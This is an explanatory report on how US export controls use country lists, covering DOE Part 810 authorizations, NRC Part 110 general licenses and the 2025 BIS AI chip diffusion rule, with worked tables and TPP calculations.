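# Country tiers in US nuclear export authorizations and the 2025 AI diffusion rule

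## How US export law uses destinations to decide what needs a license

US export controls are federal rules on sending sensitive goods, software and know-how abroad, and an export license is the government's permission to send them. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the recipient, the intended use and the destination. The destination is the easiest of these to check because it appears on the shipping papers, which don't show what the buyer will actually do with a reactor part or computer chip.

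Federal agencies have built much of US export law on lists of countries. The Energy Department keeps a list of places to which American companies may send most civil nuclear technology without asking permission first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil uses of nuclear material, uses country lists for exports of reactors, parts and fuel. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same method to artificial intelligence. Its AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers, and a country's tier determined how easily buyers there could get advanced AI chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

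All three systems use destination as a stand-in for the risk of misuse. It can be a very good one when a government admits inspectors and polices its own exporters, because this lowers the risk for every buyer on its territory, and a rule based on that fact is easy to apply. Destination becomes less reliable the more often goods move on after delivery, companies with head offices in one country own warehouses in another, or customers rent computing power from foreign data centers without importing anything.

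### Permission by rule and permission by application

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material* (1978) defines two kinds of NRC license, general and specific. The NRC issues a general license by rule, and any exporter whose shipment fits its terms can use it without applying. That exporter still counts as a licensee and must obey other applicable federal and state requirements. A specific license is a document that the NRC issues to a named exporter, for specified equipment or material, after reviewing an application.

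The Energy Department has the same two categories, which it calls general and specific authorizations. BIS instead first requires a license for an item, then publishes license exceptions that let exporters ship without one if they meet stated conditions.

When an exporter has to apply for permission, officials learn who the buyer is before anything leaves the country, and they can refuse. For nuclear technology, the Secretary of Energy can authorize a transfer only if the State Department concurs, and only after consulting the Defense and Commerce Departments and the NRC, according to the Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016). When a rule already gives permission, officials may hear nothing until a report arrives, if the rule requires one at all. They judged the whole class of shipments when they wrote the rule. The destination is usually a large part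 of what defines that class, so a poor choice of countries does the most harm in permissions given by rule.

### Two ways to write a country list

A country list can name either permitted destinations, which get easier treatment, or restricted destinations, which get stricter treatment. An unlisted country gets the stricter treatment in the first case and the easier treatment in the second.

The choice between a permitted list and a restricted list matters mainly for countries that officials haven't considered, such as a newly independent state or a place that suddenly acquires a chip trade. Under a permitted list, buyers there need case-by-case approval until an official adds the country, while under a restricted list they can buy without it until an official notices a reason to stop them. The choice makes little difference for countries that officials have considered carefully, because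 either kind of list can apply lenient rules to France and strict ones to North Korea.

An agency is also more likely to hear about a country it wrongly left off a permitted list than one it wrongly left off a restricted list. The first mistake slows harmless sales, so exporters and the foreign government have good reason to complain, while the people who profit from the second have good reason to keep quiet.

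The Energy Department adopted a list of permitted destinations in 2015, in its first comprehensive revision of the nuclear technology rules since 1986. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead keeps two lists of countries subject to limits. Exporters cannot use any general license for the countries it calls embargoed, but they can use some for those it calls restricted, within limits on material and quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also relied on restricted lists for AI chips before the diffusion rule, and its later experience shows that such lists can omit risky destinations. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the BIS rule that removed the tiers, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by name because BIS judged that chips sent there ran a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to a user or country the license did not cover.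 None of the five belonged to the groups of restricted countries that BIS had been using.

### Which agency licenses what

An American company that sells a nuclear power reactor abroad needs permission from the NRC for the reactor and its fuel, and from the Energy Department for the design data, operating manuals and training of foreign staff. If the company also supplies a control room simulator, that export falls under BIS rules.

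| Agency | What it licenses | Permission by rule | Permission by application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department (10 CFR Part 810) | Nuclear technology and assistance | General authorization | Specific authorization |
| NRC (10 CFR Part 110) | Reactors, nuclear components and nuclear material | General license | Specific license |
| BIS (Export Administration Regulations) | Dual-use goods, software and technology, including AI chips | License exception | License |

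The Energy Department's authority comes from section 57b(2) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The section requires anyone who takes part, even indirectly, in producing "special nuclear material" (plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium) outside the United States to get the Secretary of Energy's authorization. Because reactors make plutonium as they run, the department applies the provision to ordinary power-plant technology as well as to the obviously dangerous kinds. It excludes turbines and other equipment that a coal or gas plant would also have. The department requires specific authorization for the most sensitive technologies, which include uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, whatever the destination.

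The NRC defines an export as a physical transfer. BIS handles dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military (or nuclear and non-nuclear) applications. It therefore licenses some items that nuclear plants need but other industries also buy, such as bulk zirconium and maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Sometimes the intended use determines which agency is responsible. An exporter of heavy water applies to the NRC if the water is for a reactor and deals with Commerce if it is for any other purpose.

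These rules rely on 123 agreements and international safeguards. A 123 agreement, named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, sets the terms of peaceful nuclear trade between the United States and another country or group of countries. The terms include a promise of peaceful use and a requirement for US consent before material moves to a third country. Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted civil nuclear material to weapons. The factors the Department of Energy considers in choosing its generally authorized destinations include whether a country has a 123 agreement, its nonproliferation credentials and the scale of its nuclear trade with the United States. No international inspectorate makes similar checks on AI chips, so regulators have less information for a chip rule based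 on destinations.

### The BIS country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups and refers to the groups throughout its regulations. Group D contains the countries of concern. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* divides it into five columns: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical or biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and countries under a US arms embargo (D:5). D:5 includes China. Macau is in Group D but not in D:5, which is why the chip rules often refer to "D:5 or Macau".

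BIS copies the members of D:5 from the State Department's arms embargoes, and where the two differ, the State Department's list controls. For instance, the State Department took Cambodia off its embargo list in November 2025, and BIS followed in February 2026 with its *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026), without needing to decide again whether chips could safely go there.

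For most goods, the license requirement comes from the control on the item itself, and a country's membership in Group D determines which license exceptions an exporter can still use. When the UAE was in D:3 and D:4, for example, an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati defense show, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Groups A:5 and A:6 make more exceptions available for exports to partner countries. A country can be in both Group A and Group D, as Israel is.

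### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS relied more heavily on the country groups to control AI chips. On October 7, 2022, it released the first broad controls on advanced computing chips and the machines that make them, aimed at China's military modernization and surveillance. BIS argued that AI models trained on such chips could help design weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. By 2023, exporters needed a license to send the chips to China or Macau.

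A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to every country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. The bureau feared that chips sent to these countries would be diverted to China and Macau. Applications for D:5 countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial, while those for the newly covered D:1 and D:4 countries generally had a presumption of approval. For buyers in the second group, the requirement mostly gave officials a chance to review the deal before the chips shipped.

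BIS considered the buyer's headquarters as well as the chips' destination. It required a license, with a presumption of denial, for sales to any company that was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the chips were going. Chips for a Chinese company's data center in Europe therefore needed a license. BIS was less sure how exporters would find out who owned a buyer, and asked for public comments on how to define a headquarters and whether companies could get the information they needed.

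BIS wanted to stop the resale of chips, but it chose countries using lists that had grown out of other concerns. A country's place in D:4 reflects concern about missiles, which is at best indirect evidence about what its computer distributors do. The UAE came under the 2023 chip requirement through D:4. When BIS removed it from that group in July 2026, it kept the chip requirement in place through a separate provision, except for the Emirati government and approved companies, according to the Federal Register. Evidently the missile listing had never been the real reason for watching chip sales there. Using an existing list is still practical because exporters already know it and BIS doesn't have to tell any government that it has been added to a new one.

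The diffusion rule started from these controls, and in it the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was "expanding existing controls". The rule made the license requirement worldwide and used the three tiers to determine who could avoid it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also changed the 2023 review standards, moving some chips for China and Macau from presumptive denial to case-by-case review, provided they fell below set limits on computing power and memory speed.

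### Measuring chips in TPP

The diffusion rule also limited quantities, and for that BIS needed a unit. Chips differ too much in power for a simple count to mean anything, so the agency used total processing performance (TPP), a measure it already applied to decide which chips to control. The Compute Law Blog gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each operation has two steps, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers, commonly 8 or 16 bits. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

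Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion individual steps per second at 16 bits, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations. This gives it a TPP of 2 × 494.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. Sales brochures sometimes list double these speeds by assuming that the chip can skip many of the zeros in its data, but TPP doesn't include that gain. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* lists AMD's MI325X at 1,300 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 20,800.

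One H100 counts as 15,800 TPP, so a limit of a million TPP allows about 63 of them. One exception in the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), let exporters send up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single recipient. That is about 1,700 H100s or 1,290 MI325Xs. The White House also gave a figure of 1,700 advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The November 2026 rule uses the same unit for remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, supplied to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau.

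TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance. Nvidia's H200 has the same logic die (the part that does the calculating) as its predecessor, the H100, so the two have essentially the same TPP. A limit based on TPP alone therefore treats them as equal, even though the H200 has more and faster memory and IFP rates it as the better chip for inference, which means running a finished AI model.

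## The Energy Department's list of generally authorized destinations

Part 810 controls knowledge, in the form of blueprints, operating manuals, computer codes, training and advice. It sets no quantity limits like the ones BIS measures in TPP. Whether an American company may share this knowledge abroad without first asking the Energy Department depends on its subject and who will receive it.

Most of the current text comes from the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015). Its controls begin with the chemical conversion of uranium after milling and continue through enrichment, fuel fabrication and reactors to the reprocessing of spent fuel. In a power plant, they cover the reactor vessel, the equipment that regulates power in the core, and the parts that touch or control the primary coolant, which carries heat away from the core. They exclude published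 information, the results of fundamental research, uranium mining and most work on fusion. A conversation, such as one during a sales bid or plant tour, falls under Part 810 only if it reveals controlled technical data, whatever its purpose.

### The finding behind every authorization

Under section 57b(2) of the Atomic Energy Act, the Secretary of Energy may authorize this work only after determining that it will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States", meaning harmful or hostile to it. The State Department must agree with the finding.

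The Secretary makes the same finding for a general authorization as for a specific one, but applies it to all the ordinary civil transfers that American companies might make to a country rather than to one proposed transfer. Under a general authorization, nobody asks the recipient's government for nonproliferation assurances. The Department of Energy called the general authorization an administrative tool for avoiding unnecessary reviews for countries that pose little or no proliferation risk and are known nuclear trading partners.

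General authorization saves exporters a good deal of waiting. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main trade association, asked the department to let officials below the Secretary approve applications, but the department replied that the Atomic Energy Act doesn't allow it. The department also refused to set itself a deadline, because many applications depend on assurances from a foreign government and it would have to reject an application whenever that government was slow to answer.

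According to eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities*, § 810.6(a) permits work at facilities in the countries, or with the entities, named in Appendix A, as long as the work involves none of the sensitive technology described in § 810.7.

### The 51 entries in Appendix A

The Department of Energy added Thailand to Appendix A in 2026, bringing the list to 51 entries. CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 810*, a copy of the regulation from January 2026, lists the other 50.

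| Region | Generally authorized destinations |
|---|---|
| European Union | All 27 member states |
| Rest of Europe | Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Indonesia, Japan, Kazakhstan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand, Vietnam |
| Middle East and Africa | Morocco, South Africa, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| Americas | Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Chile (in part), Mexico |
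| International organizations | International Atomic Energy Agency |

The US 123 agreement with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, covers the EU countries. Croatia came under that agreement when it joined Euratom in July 2013, so the department put it on the 2015 list.

According to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List* (2026), the list is limited to countries that have a 123 agreement and raise no other policy or security concerns for the US government. China and Russia have agreements but are not on the list. The department has applied the agreement requirement somewhat flexibly. In 2015 it kept Norway on the list, even though Norway's agreement had expired, because the US and Norway were negotiating a new one.

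The IAEA, an international organization, can appear on the list because § 810.6(a) covers listed entities as well as listed countries. Taiwan has no formal diplomatic relations with the United States, so Part 810 defines "country" to include it, in line with the Taiwan Relations Act.

Chile's entry covers only activities related to INFCIRC/834, an IAEA information circular. Mexico's entry was similarly limited in 2015, when the department listed the country on the basis of its arrangements with the IAEA. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, suggested wording that would add other countries to the list as they concluded similar agreements, but the department preferred to consider each country separately. The department has since removed the restriction on Mexico but not the one on Chile, so a company needs a specific authorization to help Chile with a power reactor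 unrelated to INFCIRC/834.

Ukraine is on the list, but exporters must follow a special provision, § 810.14. In 2015 the country had 15 reactors, which produced about half its electricity and depended almost entirely on Russia for fuel and services. The department wanted Ukraine to be able to run them without Russian support, so it had reason to make American help easy to get. But the Ukrainian government had lost control of part of its territory, and the department thought sending technology there posed a proliferation risk. It therefore listed Ukraine with a notice requirement. Exporters must notify the department at least ten days before starting work and confirm the transfer within ten days afterwards. If the Secretary objects, the company loses the general authorization for that transfer and must apply for a specific one. Most country lists have no similar provision for countries whose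 governments don't control all their territory.

### Technology that needs approval everywhere

A place in Appendix A opens the way only to ordinary civil technology. Section 810.7 lists the activities that need specific authorization even in France or Canada:

- enriching uranium, or separating isotopes by a process that would also work on uranium or plutonium
- making nuclear fuel that contains plutonium
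- producing heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on unenriched uranium
- reprocessing spent fuel, which recovers the plutonium in it
- developing or running reactors and accelerator-driven systems designed to make plutonium or uranium-233

The same section covers "sensitive nuclear technology", meaning unpublished information that is important to designing, building or operating an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plant.

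Under Part 810, a company can transfer technology without applying for authorization only if both the destination and the technology qualify. Babcock & Wilcox, an American reactor supplier, proposed a list of widely available technologies that companies could send without applying to any country not under embargo. Others in the industry argued that foreign vendors sell light-water reactor technology freely, so American controls make American companies lose business and do little to prevent proliferation. The department rejected the proposal because the Secretary had made findings about destinations but not about which technologies were harmless. It does count the availability of comparable technology from other suppliers in an exporter's favor, but only after the exporter has applied.

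### Safety work in unlisted countries

Because a nuclear accident can harm neighboring countries, Section 810.6(c) authorizes some safety work at reactors outside the listed countries. An American company can respond to a current or imminent radiological emergency that seriously threatens people outside the site, provided the department judges that nobody can deal with it by other means. The company must first notify the department in writing, and the department has 48 hours to object.

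Companies can also help with routine operational safety at existing civilian reactors under IAEA safeguards. This covers bringing a plant up to national or international safety standards, and includes probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how likely different accidents are. The regulation classes such help as generally authorized, but in practice a company goes through a faster version of the ordinary application. It must submit the same information and get written approval, for which the rule allows 45 days.

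A group of utilities asked the department to extend the provision to new plants, arguing that American safety experience does the most good at the design stage. The department refused because information shared during design and construction poses a much higher proliferation risk. Both points are fair, since the knowledge needed to design a safer reactor overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to design a reactor at all. The department also rejected a broader definition of operational safety that would have covered design improvements and efficiency gains.

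Section 810.6 has a few smaller permissions that don't depend on the list, including ones for exchange programs approved by the State Department and for certain methods of extracting molybdenum-99, a medical isotope.

### Reports and onward transfers

A company that uses the general authorization must report to the department within 30 days of starting work. The report must include the recipient's name, address and citizenship, along with a description of the work, its location and its expected end date. The company must also confirm in writing that it has an agreement with the recipient about passing the technology on. If a later transfer would fall outside the terms of § 810.6, the American company must first get the department's written approval. A Polish utility could therefore share a reactor manual with a Czech one, but the American supplier would need approval before the manual went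 to an Indian company.

Holders of specific authorizations also report within 30 days of starting, and again when they finish, stop early or decide not to go ahead. The department can ask anyone for more information at any time. It can revoke even a general authorization if a company fails to report, reports falsely or is found to be doing something harmful to US interests. A willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation.

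A report that arrives on day 30 lets the department identify who has the technology and who is responsible for it. The report comes too late to stop the transfer, since blueprints can be sent abroad in seconds.

### When nationality counts as a destination

Part 810 treats sharing technology with a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even when everyone involved is in the same US office. This is called a deemed export, or a deemed re-export when it happens at a workplace in a third country.

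An American reactor design company can hire an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, but it needs a specific authorization before sharing controlled reactor designs with them, because India is not on the list. The application describes the engineer's education, jobs and immigration status and lists every country where they have lived for more than six months. The engineer must also sign a promise not to disclose the technology without the department's permission or use it for any nuclear explosive or military purpose. The company can share the same designs with a Polish colleague without an application, but it needs specific authorization to share enrichment technology with any foreign national. If the Indian engineer becomes a lawful permanent resident of the United States, Part 810 no longer restricts what the company can share with them.

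When a person has ties to more than one country, BIS goes by the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, while the Energy Department considers all of them. An Indian citizen with permanent residence in Canada can therefore count as Canadian for a BIS license, but the department would still consider their Indian citizenship under Part 810. Companies and university export officers asked the department to adopt the BIS approach, but it chose to keep deciding such cases individually.

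The main exception, § 810.6(b), relies on a check of the individual instead of their nationality. A citizen of an unlisted country can receive controlled technology while working at an NRC-licensed facility if they have passed the NRC's review for unescorted access, work lawfully for a US employer and sign a confidentiality agreement. The employer must also report the access. The NRC's review includes a psychological interview, drug testing and a check of past employment. Companies asked the department to accept a lighter review, based mainly on an FBI search for criminal records, but it declined. It also refused to extend the permission to workers who had left the plant, since they could have lost their access for many reasons.

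Under the 1986 regulations, many specific authorizations were for foreign employees. The French nuclear company AREVA warned that the 2015 rule would make skilled jobs harder to fill, because removing a country from the list of generally authorized destinations also restricts its citizens who work elsewhere.

### The 2015 reversal

In 2015 the department replaced a 1986 list of restricted destinations, which named 73 countries, with a list of permitted ones. The text accompanying the new rule gives a total of 51 permitted destinations, but the appendix printed with it has 50 entries.

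By the department's count, a net 74 countries lost the general authorization they had held by default, roughly doubling the number that needed specific, case-by-case authorization from 73 to 147. Kazakhstan, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam had needed specific authorization but were now on the permitted list. China, India and Russia needed specific authorization under both systems.

The Department of Energy gave its reasons under the heading "Classification of Foreign Destinations". In deciding what was inimical to US interests, the Secretary had to consider that new countries had formed since the original rule and that some states had little ability to manage or deter proliferation on their territory. Utilities had pointed to countries such as Jordan, Namibia and New Zealand, which took part in nonproliferation treaties and safeguards. The department answered that joining treaties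 was important to a country's case but not enough by itself.

The change also brought the list closer to the statute, because a list of permitted destinations shows where the Secretary has made the finding that section 57b(2) requires. A country's absence from the list is less informative. New Zealand is absent, for example, and the department describes the list as a tool for known trading partners, which suggests that a country with no nuclear power industry can be left off without having given cause for suspicion.

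The department expected little disruption because, it said, the 74 countries had no civil nuclear programs and no near-term plans for them. It estimated that the countries losing general authorization would make up well under 1 percent of the market to 2030. Its main estimate was that the reclassifications would cost exporters about $23 million a year and bring in about $43 million through easier trade with the countries that gained it. Those figures assume that the change would affect 20 percent of projected trade with the reclassified countries. The department tried values from 10 to 40 percent and had no firm basis for choosing 20. The Nuclear Energy Institute expected the revisions to cost the industry $10 million a year.

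The department predicted that the new list would not substantially increase paperwork, yet it also expected annual filings under Part 810 to rise 44 percent, from 322 to 463. New reporting duties for foreign employees may explain some of that rise. The department put the number of exporters at 145 companies and other organizations, few enough for officials to know most of them by name.

Companies whose existing work had lost its general authorization could continue that work while their applications were pending, as long as they applied by August 24, 2015. Some exporters warned that the new list would offend friendly governments.

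### One design package in three countries

Suppose an American company owns a design package for a light-water power reactor, including drawings of the core and cooling system, the computer codes used to design them, and operating manuals. It also owns a package on uranium enrichment.

| Package and destination | Provision | Needed before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor design to Poland | § 810.6(a) | No application |
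| Reactor design to India | § 810.7(a) | Specific authorization |
| Reactor design to Thailand before April 13, 2026 | § 810.7(a) | Specific authorization |
| Reactor design to Thailand from April 13, 2026 | § 810.6(a) | No application |
| Enrichment technology to Poland | § 810.7(c) | Specific authorization, with extra conditions |

For Poland, the company makes its agreement with the customer about onward transfers, sends the reactor package and reports within 30 days.

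A company that wants to transfer nuclear technology to India must apply to the Secretary of Energy and wait for a decision. The Secretary weighs ten factors, and India's record on them is mixed. India has a 123 agreement with the United States, already runs its own reactors and can buy from other suppliers. But it has never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and it doesn't accept IAEA safeguards on all of its peaceful nuclear material. The Secretary can still approve the transfer.

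The department dropped Thailand from the list in 2015 because its 123 agreement had expired. A new agreement took effect on July 9, 2025, but it didn't automatically restore Thailand to the list. For another nine months the company would still have had to apply, as it would for India. The Secretary granted Thailand general status on April 13, 2026, in the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities Secretarial Determination*, which the Federal Register published a month later. The company could then send the same drawings to the same Thai customer and report afterwards. Morgan Lewis advised that exporters could withdraw pending applications, and the change also covered Thai nationals working for American companies.

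Poland's place on the list does not authorize the enrichment package, so the company must apply for authorization. The Polish government must give written nonproliferation assurances and accept the technology on terms that prevent anyone from copying the plant without authorization. The work may not produce uranium enriched above 20 percent, and security arrangements must be in place to protect it. The company must also show that it will withhold design and manufacturing know-how as far as practicable, sharing only what Poland needs to regulate the plant and to install and run it safely.

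## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general licenses

The NRC controls exports of reactor parts, while the Energy Department controls exports of the drawings for them. The NRC also controls exports of nuclear material, from reactor fuel down to the milligram or so of tritium in a luminous sign. Exporters can send some of these goods under general licenses, each of which specifies an item, a quantity and a set of destinations.

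To create a general license, the NRC amends its regulations in coordination with the State, Energy, Defense and Commerce Departments. It must find that the exports will not be inimical to the common defense and security or pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. The Secretary of Energy makes a similar finding about whole countries, while the NRC's finding covers particular goods in particular amounts. Babcock & Wilcox wanted something similar to the NRC's approach from the Energy Department when it proposed a list of widely available technologies.

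### No single ranking of countries

The NRC keeps several country lists for different purposes, and a country can be favored under one and restricted under another. The embargoed and restricted lists limit what exporters can send. A third list covers the destinations for minor reactor components. A fourth covers the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), 48 governments, including the United States, that agree on guidelines for nuclear exports. Under a general license, exporters can send NSG members small amounts of a few isotopes, such as plutonium-238, that they can send to other countries only inside certain devices.

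One list affects only how long a license lasts. The NRC's *Appendix P* page names 58 destinations for which exporters of the stronger radioactive sources can get licenses valid for up to ten years. Licenses for other countries usually last one or two years.

| Country | Embargoed or restricted | Reactor component list | NSG list | Ten-year source licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
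| Australia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Restricted | No | No | No |
| Iran | Embargoed | No | No | No |

An American company can therefore ship certain reactor parts to Indonesia without applying, but not to Australia. China and Russia are on the NSG list because they are members of the group, which doesn't mean the US government trusts them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC can remove a country from a general license at any time after "significant adverse developments" there, so exporters have to check for removals as well as the lists.

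Exporters also cannot use a general license if they know, or have reason to believe, that the material will go into illegal activity, uranium enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production or the making of plutonium fuel, unless a 123 agreement already authorizes the work.

### Small quantities for most of the world

Section 110.21 covers special nuclear material. Exporters can send it to any country that is neither embargoed nor restricted in shipments of up to 0.001 "effective kilogram", with a yearly limit of 0.1 effective kilogram per country. The unit gives more weight to material that is closer to weapons grade. For plutonium and uranium-233 it is simply the weight in kilograms, so the shipment limit is one gram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the formula is:

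effective kilograms = weight of uranium in kilograms × (enrichment)²

At 1 percent enrichment, 10 kg of uranium counts as 10 × 0.01², or 0.001 effective kilograms, which is the limit for a shipment. At 5 percent, roughly the level of ordinary power reactor fuel, the limit allows 400 grams, and at 93 percent it allows little more than a gram. These amounts suit laboratories and instrument makers. A utility buying fuel by the ton needs a supplier with a specific license. The supplier can later replace a damaged fuel element under the general license, however, if the damaged element has not been in a reactor and is returned.

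Section 110.22 covers source material, meaning natural or depleted uranium and thorium. The usual limits are 10 kg per shipment and 1,000 kg a year to any one country. The yearly limit is 500 kg for material subject to US commitments to Canada.

The yearly limit does more than the shipment limits to control how much a country receives. A shipment is one lot of freight sent by one shipper to one recipient on one bill of lading, so several lots of the same material can travel on the same truck if each has its own papers.

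Section 110.23 covers byproduct material, which includes the radioactive isotopes that reactors and accelerators produce for medicine and industry. Exporters can send many of these isotopes to any country that isn't embargoed, but stronger sources need a specific license because the NRC took them out of the general license in 2005. The limit for tritium is 10 curies (about a milligram) per item for most countries and 40 curies for NSG members. Section 110.24 covers heavy water and other forms of deuterium for use in reactors.

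The NRC uses lists of restricted destinations for all these materials. Wrongly leaving a country off a list does less harm when the exporter can send only a few kilograms of natural uranium at a time.

### Embargoed and restricted destinations

As of July 15, 2026, the NRC's embargoed destinations were Cuba, Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. An exporter needs a specific license to send even a thorium gas mantle for a camping lantern to any of these countries.

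The restricted destinations were Afghanistan, Andorra, Angola, Burma, Djibouti, India, Israel, Libya, Pakistan and South Sudan. The NRC adds countries to this list on the recommendation of the Executive Branch. The regulation does not include reasons for individual entries, even surprising ones such as Andorra.

The NRC rarely changes either list. It last amended the embargoed list in 2007 and the restricted list in 2013. The NRC's *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Materials* (2000), which added Sudan to the embargoed list, defined embargoed countries as those under a US trade embargo. The current definition does not mention a trade embargo.

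For restricted destinations, the shipment limits for uranium, thorium and deuterium fall to a tenth of the usual amount, and some yearly limits fall much further:

| Item | Usual limit per shipment | Restricted destinations | Usual limit per year | Restricted destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or depleted uranium, thorium | 10 kg | 1 kg | 1,000 kg | 100 kg |
| Heavy water for reactors | 50 kg | 5 kg | 1,000 kg | 25 kg |
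| Other deuterium for reactors | 10 kg | 1 kg | 200 kg | 5 kg |
| Plutonium or enriched uranium (effective kg) | 0.001 | None | 0.1 | None |

Exporters can still send restricted countries tiny amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium inside finished products. For example, the sensing part of an instrument can contain up to 3 grams of enriched uranium or 0.1 gram of plutonium. Shipments of more than one curie of americium-241 must be inside industrial control or oil exploration equipment, an allowance useful to oil producers such as Angola and Libya. In each case, the material is hard to collect in quantity, and the buyer has an obvious use for the product that contains it.

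Here is how the limits apply to three countries:

| Single shipment | France | India (restricted) | Iran (embargoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of natural uranium | General license | General license | Specific license |
| 5 kg of natural uranium | General license | Specific license | Specific license |
| 400 g of uranium enriched to 5 percent | General license | Specific license | Specific license |
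| Instrument sensor containing 0.1 g of plutonium | General license | General license | Specific license |

The Indian buyer could also receive the 5 kg in five 1 kg shipments, each with its own papers, as long as the year's total for India stayed within 100 kg. If the exporter applies for a specific license instead, the NRC must send the application to the Executive Branch, as it does every application for an embargoed or restricted country.

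### Minor reactor components

The NRC lists 35 permitted destinations for reactor parts in Section 110.26: every EU member except Croatia, plus Canada, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company can send any number of qualifying parts to these destinations, subject to reporting, but needs a specific license for any other country.

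Part 110 has its own Appendix A, which lists reactor equipment and is separate from the Energy Department's Appendix A of destinations. It has 11 entries, and the general license covers entries 5 through 11. These minor components include heat exchangers, the zirconium tubes that hold fuel pellets, and a catchall for other parts especially designed for a reactor.

The parts must be of US origin, although some foreign content is allowed if no supplier government has attached conditions to it. They must also be for a power or research reactor moderated by light or heavy water. A company can send half-finished parts to a listed destination for completion or repair if they will then go into a reactor in the United States or another listed destination. The license excludes parts for research reactors that can run continuously above 5 megawatts of thermal power, a limit the NRC added in 2000 to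 match Part 810.

A country joins the component list by promising, under section 109(b) of the Atomic Energy Act, not to use the parts for explosive purposes and not to pass them to a third country without US permission. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Latvia, Lithuania, New Zealand and Romania joined in 2000 after giving general assurances of this kind. Without general assurances, American officials would have to seek assurances for individual exports.

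### Exports that always need a specific license

Some exports need a specific license even when they are going to France or Japan:

- a complete reactor, or parts that together make up essentially a complete one
- a reactor pressure vessel, primary coolant pump, complete control rod system, or machine that refuels a reactor while it runs
- plants for enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication, uranium conversion or heavy water production, and equipment especially designed for them
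- nuclear grade graphite for use in a reactor
- radioactive waste
- five isotopes of americium, californium and curium

The rule on complete reactors stops a company from exporting a power plant one minor component at a time. The NRC treats the four pieces of equipment in the second item as major components, and its definition of a "utilization facility" includes each of them as well as the reactor. An application to export a single pressure vessel therefore gets much the same review as an application for a whole reactor.

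Suppose a Japanese utility orders a heat exchanger and a pressure vessel for a light-water power reactor from an American manufacturer. The manufacturer can ship the heat exchanger without applying for a license, because it is a minor component and Japan is on the component list, but it must report the export. To export the pressure vessel, it must file an application, pay a fee and describe the equipment's value and intended use. The Executive Branch then judges whether the export would be inimical to US security, and the NRC's commissioners review the application themselves.

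They must consider whether IAEA safeguards will apply, whether physical security is adequate, and whether Japan will seek US consent before sending the vessel elsewhere. A facility export must also come under a 123 agreement. If the NRC hasn't acted within 60 days of receiving the Executive Branch's judgment, it must explain the delay to the applicant in writing, though it doesn't have to decide by then.

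### Shipping a part and its drawings

A buyer generally needs installation instructions to use a heat exchanger. If those instructions contain controlled technical data, the exporter also has to follow the Department of Energy's Part 810 rules, which have a different list of permitted destinations from the NRC's.

| Listed by | Destinations |
|---|---|
| Both agencies (34) | All EU members except Croatia; Canada, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, United Kingdom |
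| NRC only (1) | New Zealand |
| Energy Department only (17) | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Chile (in part), Croatia, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Morocco, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand, Turkey, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, IAEA |

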